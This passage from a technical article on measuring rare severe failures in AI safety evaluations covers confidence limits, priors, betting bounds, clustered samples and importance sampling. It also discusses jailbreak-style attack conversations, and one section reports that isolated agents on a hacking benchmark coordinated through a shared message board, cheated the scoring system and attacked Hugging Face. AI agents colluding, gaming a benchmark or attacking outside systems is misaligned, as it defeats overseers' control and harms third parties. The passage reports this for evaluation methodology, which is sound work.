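Suppose A's sample contains no severe failures and 98 outputs scoring 1. Assigning 0.045 of the 0.05 error probability to the severe part gives an upper limit of 0.155% on the severe failure rate, which contributes 1.55 at 1,000 per failure. The remaining 0.005 gives an upper limit of 0.063 on the ordinary part, so the total upper limit is 1.61. Splitting the 0.05 equally would give 1.90.

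The next table uses the same 9-to-1 division for intervals with two ends.

| Severe failures in the sample | 95% interval for the rate | 95% interval for A's expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.18% | 0.04 to 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.001% to 0.28% | 0.05 to 2.91 |
| 2 | 0.012% to 0.36% | 0.15 to 3.74 |
| 5 | 0.08% to 0.58% | 0.83 to 5.97 |

These intervals exclude A's expected harm only when the sample contains six or more severe failures, so they contain it in about 98% of tests, compared with 86% for the usual interval. They also prevent the worst ranking error, which is to report that A is four times safer when neither model's sample contains a severe failure. In that case, the intervals are 0.04 to 1.96 for A and 0.18 to 2.12 for B, and they overlap too much to support that claim.

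The table counts every severe failure as exactly 1,000. If severity varies, a guaranteed upper limit has to use the highest possible score, and a guaranteed lower limit has to use the severe-failure threshold.

### Error bars for small and large tests

The most common error bars in AI evaluation rely on the central limit theorem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends them for any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance. For yes-or-no scores on n questions with an observed failure rate q, the standard error is √(q(1 − q) / n). If the evaluation finds no severe failures, q and the standard error are both 0, so the interval is the single point 0.

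Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with 200 datasets of each size, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

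Their full title limits the warning to tests with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but the problem can be worse for A, whose test is 20 times as large as their largest, because the number of failures matters more than the number of outputs. Most of their simulated models succeeded and failed fairly often, whereas A produces two severe failures in 2,000 outputs. Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, but that figure comes from an example about comparing average scores, in which right and wrong answers are both common.

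Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which q lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is computed from p instead of q. Solving for p gives

(q + z² / 2n ± z × √(q(1 − q) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

with z = 1.96. At q = 0, the interval runs from 0 to z² / (n + z²), so it doesn't collapse. The other alternative is a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally plausible before the test. The table applies the methods to 2,000 outputs.

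| Method | Interval with no severe failure | Interval with two | Tests in which it contains A's rate | Tests in which it contains B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 0 to 0 | −0.04% to 0.24% | 86% | 18% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.18% | 0.01% to 0.36% | 98% | 98% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.19% | 0.03% to 0.36% | 95% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.001% to 0.18% | 0.03% to 0.36% | 95% | 82% |

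Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. For severe failures the difference in width is small, and only Clopper-Pearson guarantees its coverage at every rate. The Bayesian interval contains B's true rate of 0.01% less often because a single severe failure raises its lower limit to 0.012%. These errors are on the cautious side because they overstate the failure rate.

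### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with mean a / (a + b). After a test with K failures in n outputs, the distribution becomes Beta(a + K, b + n − K). So a and b work roughly like the numbers of failures and harmless outputs the evaluator had already observed.

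With no severe failures among 2,000 outputs, different priors lead to quite different conclusions:

| Prior | Average rate before the test | Average rate after | 95% upper limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 998) | 0.2% | 0.067% | 0.16% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 0.050% | 0.15% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 50% | 0.025% | 0.10% |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.025% |

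The estimated rate and the estimated harm from severe failures both vary by a factor of eight, with the harm ranging from 0.08 to 0.67. The data can't show which estimates are right because a test with no severe failures barely distinguishes low rates from one another. Such a result would occur 82% of the time at a rate of one in 10,000 and 99.8% of the time at one in a million. Below a rate of about one in 2,000, the prior almost entirely determines the shape of the posterior distribution.

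Bowyer and colleagues tested Bayesian intervals whose uniform prior didn't match the true distribution of success rates. The intervals were too wide in small samples, but the mismatch mattered less as the samples grew. However, the distributions they tried center on success rates of 17%, 50% and 83%, so the result is weak evidence about how the intervals perform when failures occur once in 1,000 outputs.

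An evaluator who uses an optimistic prior needs evidence for it. A Beta(1, 9,999) prior, for example, carries about as much weight as 10,000 earlier outputs, nearly all harmless. An evaluator without comparable data should use a vaguer prior or report the Clopper-Pearson limit.

### Graded scores and the need for a cap

Splitting scores at a threshold discards information if severe failures differ in severity. An evaluator may prefer a confidence limit on expected harm that uses every score directly, but this requires an outside assumption about the highest scores.

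*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) applies Bahadur and Savage's impossibility theorem to scores that can't be negative and concludes that no useful upper limit exists for their mean without further restrictions. To see why, suppose model A is altered so that one in a million of its outputs gets an enormous score S instead of its usual score. A test of 2,000 outputs contains such an output only 0.2% of the time, so the altered model nearly always produces the same samples as A. Its expected harm, however, is higher by about S / 1,000,000. A limit that holds for the altered model in 95% of tests must therefore exceed this amount in at least 94.8% of tests of A. Since S can be arbitrarily large, the limit has to be infinite in those tests.

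A lower limit is still possible, because undiscovered severe failures can only raise the expected harm. For an upper limit, the evaluator has to restrict the distribution of harm. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, assume that the data lie in a known range. A known bound on the variance also works, as in Catoni's method.

The cap then affects the upper limit even if no output scores near it. In A's clean sample, the upper limit of 1.61 depends on the maximum score being 1,000. If the scale went up to a million, the same 2,000 scores would give a limit of about 1,550.

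### The empirical Bernstein bound

The range-based margin of 30.4 for the sample mean comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is the same for every sample. Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller margin when the variance is small, but the evaluator has to know a limit on the variance. According to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, this led Audibert and colleagues and then Maurer and Pontil to develop empirical Bernstein bounds, which estimate the variance from the data. In Maurer and Pontil's version, for scores between 0 and M, the expected harm is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

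sample mean + s × √(2 log(2/δ) / n) + 7M × log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where s is the observed standard deviation. The last term protects against an s that is too low because the sample missed the worst outputs. For A, with an M of 1,000 and a δ of 0.05, it is 4.31. A sample without severe failures then gives

0.049 + 0.013 + 4.31 = 4.37

and a sample with two gives 1.049 + 1.92 + 4.31 = 7.28. Both limits are valid but much higher than necessary.

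### Limits from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas obtain tighter limits from an imaginary game. The evaluator divides all scores by the maximum, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and picks a candidate mean m. They start with one unit of money and bet, output by output, that scores will be lower than m. After n outputs, their capital is the product of the n factors

1 + λ(m − X)

where X is the rescaled score and λ, the size of the bet, may depend only on earlier scores. If the true mean is m, the game is fair and the capital stays at 1 on average. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 1/δ, or 20 units, with a probability of at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore rule out every m at which the capital reaches 20. (To get a lower limit as well, they play a second game with bets on high scores and divide δ between the two.)

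A larger λ makes the capital grow faster when scores are 0 but also increases the loss from a severe failure. The largest bet, λ = 1 / (1 − m), risks all the capital on each output. If every score is 0, the capital grows to (1 − m)^(−n), and ruling out each m at which it reaches 20 gives the rule of three. But the first score of 1,000 reduces the capital to 0, and after that the evaluator can't rule out any value of m.

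A more cautious evaluator could risk three-quarters of their capital on each output, with λ = 0.75 / (1 − m). For a candidate mean of 2 on the original scale, a harmless output increases the capital by 0.15% and a severe failure divides it by four. In A's sample without severe failures, the capital reaches 20 for every candidate mean above 2.04. With two severe failures, it reaches 20 for every candidate mean above 3.89.

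The table compares upper limits on A's expected harm at 95% confidence.

| Method | No severe failure | Two severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem (not valid here) | 0.06 | 2.21 |
| Binomial limit plus ordinary harm | 1.61 | 3.28 |
| Betting, three-quarters at risk | 2.04 | 3.89 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4.37 | 7.28 |
| Hoeffding | 27.4 | 28.4 |

The binomial limit is lowest here because A's severe failures all have the maximum score. If the two severe failures scored 100 instead of 1,000, the betting limit would fall to 2.15, but the binomial limit would stay at 3.28 because it has to allow for failures at the maximum. The betting limit therefore suits scales on which the scores of severe failures vary widely.

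*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains why betting improves on the older bounds. The Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals correspond to games in which the capital may shrink on average even when m is the true mean, so the capital needs more data to reach 20. Betting limits also remain valid if the evaluator checks them after every output and stops at any point. Unlike the Catoni-style confidence sequence, they don't require a separate limit on the variance.

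### Why the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples with replacement from the observed scores and recording how much their averages vary. If A's sample contains no severe failure, none of the new samples can contain one. Their averages stay between about 0.04 and 0.06, like the usual interval, and drawing a million new samples doesn't help. If the original sample contains one severe failure, 37% of the new samples still contain none.

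In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals built from 10,000 resamples per dataset also had coverage well below the nominal level in small tests. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages because the central limit theorem already provides a standard error. Both methods are flawed for rare severe failures because they treat the observed scores as a complete list of what the model can do.

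### How much a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur measures the value of a clean test by how strongly it favors one hypothesis over another. Let p₁ be an unacceptable harm rate and p₀ an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under p₁ divided by its probability under p₀:

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio gives the new odds. In most examples, Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one, because safety reports often claim a reduction of this size.

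If the unacceptable rate is 1%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of ten in favor of the acceptable rate. If it is 0.1%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate by 0.77, which is 0.375 bits of evidence (one bit halves or doubles the odds). Someone who considered the acceptable and unacceptable rates equally likely before the test would still put the chance of the unacceptable rate at about 43%.

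A single harmful output in the same 520 prompts would give 0.625 bits of evidence in the other direction. If the unacceptable rate were 1%, however, 520 prompts would produce 5.2 harmful outputs on average at that rate, so a single one would be evidence for the lower rate. A clean result and a single failure give equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the unacceptable rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than 520 clean prompts.

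The number of clean prompts needed before release depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Suppose it is 100 times worse, and the model is equally likely beforehand to be unsafe, with a severe failure rate of p, or safe, with a rate of p/2. Release is then justified once the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe falls to 0.01. That takes 915 prompts without a severe failure if p is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

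A tenfold update can sound more reassuring than it is, because the 458 prompts only favor a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, and for many harms one failure in 200 outputs would still be unacceptable. The size of the update also depends on how far apart the two rates are. Model A's rate of severe failures is ten times Model B's, so 2,000 clean outputs favor B's rate by about six to one. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same test would favor the lower one by less than three to one.

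Kaur also audited eight widely used evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Their chance of detecting a reduction in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Reaching the conventional 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Placing an upper limit on a single model's harm rate takes fewer prompts. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of observing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. If the true rate is 0.1%, this takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has.

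The audit compares only the sizes of the suites, at assumed harm rates. It includes XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts test whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, so the audit's percentages do not rank the suites by how well they detect harm.

All these figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed, because the rule determines which outputs count as harmful. A stricter rule that also flags borderline outputs raises the measured failure rate, so finding no failures is more informative, but the result describes a different event.

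### Certified limits for conversations

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to whole conversations. Its framework, C3LLM, starts from a harmful goal, such as making a toxin, and generates 100 related but less harmful questions. It links questions with similar meanings and draws random sequences of them. Some sequences jump freely between questions, sometimes with a known jailbreak added. Others follow the links, or move toward the harmful goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. GPT-4o judges whether any response reveals the harmful information.

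The researchers tested six models on 68 goals in two areas, drawing 50 sequences for each goal and each way of choosing questions. They took the median of the limits across goals. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with random questions and jailbreaks, the median interval was 72.1% to 93.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 0.1% to 10.6% for chemical and biological goals, but 19.5% to 46.7% for cybercrime when the sequence ended close to the goal.

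The lower limits in these results show clearly that DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers in most such conversations. The upper limits can't establish that any model is safe, because even 50 conversations without a harmful response leave an upper limit of 7.1%. One harmful conversation in 50 gives an interval of 0.1% to 10.6%. Showing that severe failures are as rare as A's would require thousands of conversations per goal.

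The intervals also apply only to the chosen way of generating conversations, which imitates an attacker rather than an ordinary user. They don't account for mistakes by GPT-4o. With hundreds of separate 95% intervals, some are also likely to miss the true rate.

### Clustered prompts and repeated samples

If outputs depend on one another, 2,000 of them contain less information than the formulas assume. Suppose an evaluator draws ten outputs from each of 200 prompts, and each prompt produces severe failures either every time or never. The test then contains only 200 independent observations. With no severe failures, the upper limit on the rate is 1.5% instead of 0.15%, and A's expected harm could be as high as about 15. A model with A's rate would produce no severe failures in such a test 82% of the time, compared with 13.5% in a test of 2,000 separate prompts.

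Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related questions. These add a term to the variance for every pair of questions in the same group, and the terms increase the variance when scores within a group tend to deviate from the average in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the correction has no effect when a test contains no severe failures, because every score then equals the average and the added terms are all zero. The interval is still a single point. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had accurate coverage at every sample size.

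A common shortcut is to divide n by the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average and use the result as the sample size. For ten outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so 2,000 outputs become 364, and if none fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.82%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers the beta-binomial distribution, in which the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt. For the same test, this distribution gives a limit of about 0.51%, still more than three times the limit for independent outputs.

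Repeated sampling also makes it easy to confuse the share of prompts that produce a harmful response with the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur's example is the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.

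Miller handles repeated scores by averaging them for each question and computing the standard error from those averages. For severe failures, the evaluator can likewise treat the prompt as the unit and calculate a Clopper-Pearson limit on the share of prompts that produce at least one severe failure in ten attempts. If the goal is a low limit on the rate per output, 2,000 different prompts are more useful than 200 prompts with ten outputs each.

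### Agents that influence one another

Agents can make their results dependent on one another even when their tasks are separate. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which were meant to be isolated, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reconstructs what followed. Some agents noticed one another's activity in a shared software repository, and one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents joined, sent over 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the scoring system. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

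Treating these as 700 failures in 1,200 independent trials would give a rate of 58% with an interval that is too narrow, from about 55% to 61%. The trials were not independent. Many of the agents had the same motive, because their tasks were impossible to solve, and they recruited and directed one another. METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it.

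The denominator is also misleading because it counts only the 1,200 agents that joined the board. If the question is how often a large group of agents organizes an attack, the whole episode is closer to one trial with one failure. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that result runs from 2.5% to 100%.

The same problem affects tests without failures. If 2,000 agents can communicate and none attacks, the limit of 0.15% isn't justified, because a single cause may have kept them all from attacking. Testing the agents in isolation would make the trials more independent but wouldn't show how the agents behave as a group.

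Kaur applies a similar rule to human testers. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. An independent trial must carry nothing over from earlier runs. For agents, that means separate groups with no shared storage, messages or memory. If an evaluator divides 2,000 agents into 20 such groups and none attacks anything, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a group attacks something is 14%.

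## Sampling methods that find more severe failures

With plain sampling, an evaluator needs about 25,000 outputs to measure model A's rate of severe failures to within 20% (one standard error). The relative standard error of a rate p measured from n outputs is √((1 − p) / (n × p)). When p is small, this depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of severe failures. An error of 20% requires 25 expected failures, or about 250,000 outputs for model B. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million outputs.

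Evaluators need fewer samples if they sample where severe failures are more common and correct for it afterwards. Where to sample depends on why the failures are rare. A's rate of 0.1% could mean that harmful outputs are rare for every prompt, with each prompt leading to a severe failure once in 1,000 attempts. Repeating any prompt often enough would then produce one. The same rate could also mean that the harmful prompts are rare, with one prompt in 1,000 leading to a severe failure every time. In that case, repeating a harmless prompt won't produce a failure, however often evaluators do it. Real models fall between these two cases. Their overall rate is the failure probability of each prompt, averaged over the prompts that people send.

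### Oversampling risky prompts

Stratified sampling helps when risky prompts are rare but belong to a recognizable group. For example, 2% of the prompts sent to A might be risky and account for 90% of its severe failures. The evaluator sorts prompts into groups, samples more outputs from the risky ones, and then weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of actual use.

| | Share of use | Severe failure rate | Outputs in a plain test | Outputs in a stratified test |
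|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts | 2% | 4.5% | 500 | 1,500 |
| Other prompts | 98% | 0.0102% | 24,500 | 3,500 |
| Total | 100% | 0.1% | 25,000 | 5,000 |

If the stratified test finds K₁ severe failures on risky prompts and K₂ on the others, the estimated rate is

0.02 × K₁ / 1,500 + 0.98 × K₂ / 3,500

Its standard error is 0.02 percentage points, the same as for the plain test, which uses five times as many outputs. This allocation is close to the best one, which gives each group a number of outputs proportional to its share of use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results.

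A failure on a risky prompt adds 0.0013 percentage points to the estimate, while a failure on any other prompt adds 0.028. About 70% of tests contain no failures on other prompts, so the typical estimate is 0.09%. Testing only risky prompts would always miss the tenth of failures that occur on other prompts.

The shares of use have to come from real usage data. If the evaluator assumed that risky prompts made up 2% of use but they actually made up 4%, A's true rate would be 0.19%, but the evaluator would still report about 0.10%. The groups also have to separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. If severe failures were equally common in both groups, the standard error would be 17% higher than in a plain test of 5,000 outputs.

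### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual prompts or outputs. The evaluator samples from a proposal, a distribution in which harm is more common, and weights each result by how much likelier or less likely it is under the distribution of interest:

estimate = (1 / k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, p(x) is the probability of x under the distribution of interest, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal. To estimate the rate of severe failures, the evaluator sets h to 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. To estimate expected harm, the evaluator sets h to the harm score. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful result that the distribution of interest can.

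Suppose a proposal for model A produces severe failures in 20% of its outputs, with the different kinds of severe failure in the same proportions to one another as in A's outputs. Each severe failure then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, and 100 outputs are enough to estimate the severe-failure rate with a relative standard error of 20%. A severe failure's weighted harm score is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, which makes the scores much easier to average. With 2,000 outputs, the standard error of the severe part of A's expected harm falls from 0.71 to 0.045. Median-of-means now works too, because each of its 24 blocks contains about 17 severe failures and the median is close to the true value of 1.

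Real proposals match the original distribution less well. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small models that always chose their most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness came from the prompts. They estimated how often random prompts would lead to particular tokens whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 model runs and took the reference values from 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling beat methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated it, and both beat plain sampling.

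Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because its search found no prompt that led to them. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu's method did best, or tied for best, when the score penalized over- and underestimates about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, one of the older extrapolation methods did better because it tends to overestimate.

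Kim and colleagues also looked for rare prompts, using math problems with interchangeable names and numbers. They created about 100,000 variants of each of nine problems and tested three models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each variant. Failures were highly concentrated; on one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors involved the fraction 2/7. Their method samples variants in ten rounds, favoring names and numbers that appeared in earlier failures, and then weights the results.

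Plain sampling needed up to 156 times as many variants as this method to produce an equally narrow interval. Most of the ratios were above 2, but the ratio was close to 1 on a problem that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got wrong 2.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may not help when failures are spread widely or when a model answers only once. The reported gains are also for the best of many settings, chosen from those whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repetitions. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't choose settings this way.

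The measured rates could distinguish models that all looked nearly perfect. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time. Both rates are higher than the one in 100,000 in the paper's title. When a model made no errors in a million samples, the researchers could only give an upper limit of 0.0005% for its failure rate.

### Rare harmful outputs for one query

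To estimate how often a model answers a fixed query harmfully, Angell and colleagues sampled from a proposal model, a version of the model under test that is more prone to harm. Their study, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers the same five open models and 313 harmful requests as their experiment with repeated sampling. In that experiment, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of the five, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest.

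Importance sampling came close to the values from that experiment's 10,000 outputs per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. In a smaller test with harmless questions, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at estimating how often models flatter users or invent facts. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

The paper says that 500 outputs are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of one in 10,000, but the reference is too noisy to confirm this. At that probability, 10,000 outputs contain one harmful answer on average, and finding one is compatible with any rate from 0.00025% to 0.056%. The comparison also excludes requests with no harmful answer in the reference, so it can't show whether importance sampling overestimates the risk of the safest requests.

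A precise estimate for one query is also a poor guide to similar queries. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the models under test. Rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from less than one in a million to 19%. To find the overall rate of severe failures, an evaluator therefore needs estimates for many queries, weighted by how often people send each kind. If harmful requests make up one in 10,000 prompts and the model answers 1% of those requests harmfully, they add one harmful output per million prompts.

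The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

### When a few weights dominate

The weight of a whole response is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound and some responses can receive very large weights. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one model than under the other, the probabilities of the full response differ by a factor of about 17,000.

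Suppose A has two kinds of severe failure, each with a probability of 0.05%. The proposal produces the first kind in 20% of its outputs but the second in one of 200,000. Failures of the first kind then have a weight of 0.0025, and failures of the second kind have a weight of 100. In 99.5% of tests with 1,000 outputs, the second kind is absent and the estimate is about 0.05%, half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, a single output raises the estimate to about 10%, a hundred times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, but like the sample mean of A's harm scores, it is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

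The effective sample size is one way to diagnose the problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Computed over the severe failures in the sample, it is the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative. With 200 failures of the first kind and one of the second, it is 1.01, even though the sample contains 201 failures.

Another diagnostic is the tail shape of the weights. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, about 95 of them in a sample of 1,000. They recommend a warning when the estimated shape is above 0.7. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) uses the same limit for samples of more than 2,000. According to loo's *diagnostics.R*, part of a statistics package that implements the method, the limit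 now depends on the sample size S:

1 − 1 / log₁₀(S)

This gives 0.5 for 100 samples and 0.67 for 1,000. The estimated tail shape of the weights is about as fragile as that of the harm scores. With 95 weights and a true shape of 0.7, its standard error is roughly 0.17. Vehtari and colleagues also advise checking the weights multiplied by the quantity of interest, which here is the harm score. When harm scores run up to 1,000, a severe failure with a modest weight can matter more than a harmless output with a huge one.

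Both diagnostics fail if the important outputs are missing. In the 99.5% of tests that contain only the first kind of failure, all 200 failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 200, the highest possible. The evaluator can reduce this risk by drawing some of the sample from the original distribution, as Kim and colleagues do. If 10% of the sample is drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. But even if half of the sample came from A, 1,000 outputs would include the second kind of failure only about 22% of the time.

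*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful requests from three categories and a budget of 1,024 outputs. Averaged over five runs, the estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, with effective sample sizes between 1 and 6. However, the proposal used in this test was poor, since in two of the three categories it produced harmful outputs less often than Llama itself. The failures were also fairly common, at 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Averages of five plain samples of 1,024 outputs would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so plain sampling would probably have been more accurate.

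Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. The method pauses generation at several points, groups the unfinished responses and continues more of those in rare but promising groups. It reweights the responses to keep the estimate unbiased. In a test with toxic stories that occur about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

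The alternative has a clearer advantage when evaluators change their definition of harm. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, the reference probability rose from 0.004% to 0.029%. With the old samples reused, the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate of 0.012%, because its proposal rarely produced the stories that only the lower threshold counted as harmful. Most versions of the alternative gave estimates within 3% of the reference, and the worst was off by 14%.

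### Truncation, smoothing and median-of-means

Truncation, the simplest remedy for huge weights, replaces every weight above a cutoff with the cutoff. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule by Ionides that sets the cutoff at √k times the average weight. This cutoff rises as the sample grows, so the bias shrinks toward zero. The table applies this rule and median-of-means to the example with two kinds of failure, where the true rate is 0.10%.

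| Method | Estimate in 99.5% of tests | Estimate in the other 0.5% | Average estimate | Root-mean-square error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.05% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.71 |
| Truncated weights | 0.05% | 3.5% | 0.07% | 0.25 |
| Median-of-means, 24 blocks | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05 |

Both remedies lower the variance and bias the estimate downward. Neither improves the result in the 99.5% of tests without a large weight.

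Pareto smoothing is designed to cause less bias than truncation. It replaces the largest weights with the values that a fitted Pareto distribution predicts for their ranks, so they still differ instead of all dropping to one cutoff. Vehtari and colleagues then cap the new values at the largest original weight. In a simulation with weights of infinite variance, estimates from unmodified weights still jumped sharply after 100,000 draws, while truncated and smoothed estimates were more stable. When the estimated Pareto shape parameter was between 0.5 and 0.7, smoothing gave usable results and truncation had more bias. Smoothing doesn't suit the two-kinds example because the largest weights apart from the single 100 are all equal, which leaves no curve to fit.

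Similar weights appear in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would have done. Research in that field shows where the remedies fail. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) found no good practical method for choosing the cutoff at which to truncate weights. In simulations for *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), the bias of an estimator with fixed damping stopped shrinking after about 1,000 observations, so the damping has to weaken as the sample grows. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that truncation typically made no difference when the error came from many moderately large weights. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) instead uses median-of-means,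 whose guarantee can hold even with infinite variance.

Robust methods are easier to justify for weights than for raw harm scores. A score of 1,000 in a plain sample measures the harm of that output, whereas a weight of 100 reflects a mismatch between two distributions. A better proposal could reduce that weight to 0.005 without any change in the model under test. The unmodified estimate in the example is also never close to the true rate, so an evaluator may reasonably prefer an estimate that is always half the true rate to one that is occasionally a hundred times too high.

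But the output with the large weight is a real severe failure of a kind that the proposal almost never produces. Discounting it lowers the estimate, just as trimming does. The evaluator should read that output, change the proposal so that it produces such failures much more often, and sample again. Truncation and smoothing are useful when weights vary moderately, or when there is no budget for another round.

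### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Importance sampling uses only the model under test and a less safe version of it. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use blends of the two models' predictions. They measure the harm rate at blends where harm is common, then extrapolate to the model under test. This works if the logarithm of the harm rate falls linearly as the blend approaches that model.

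For example, suppose 10% of responses are harmful when the original model makes up half of the blend, and 1% when it makes up 70%. The rate falls by a factor of ten for every 20 percentage points the original model gains, so the forecast for the original model alone is 0.03%. If the second rate is really 2%, the forecast becomes 0.18%. Doubling one measurement multiplies the forecast by more than five, and an error of that size is common with 100 responses per blend.

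The researchers tested a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on 200 harmful prompts. They kept the prompts that produced no harmful response in 100 attempts and checked whether the method could identify those that produced at least one in 100,000. It separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling. This test measures only whether the method ranks prompts correctly, so forecasts all ten times too high would have scored the same. The factor of 30 is therefore not comparable to the 10 to 20 of Angell and colleagues, who compared the estimated probabilities. The importance sampling here also used the less safe model without tuning, while Angell and colleagues tuned their proposal distribution.

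Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. Unlike importance sampling, the method has no guarantee that its errors average out.

### Forecasting the worst query

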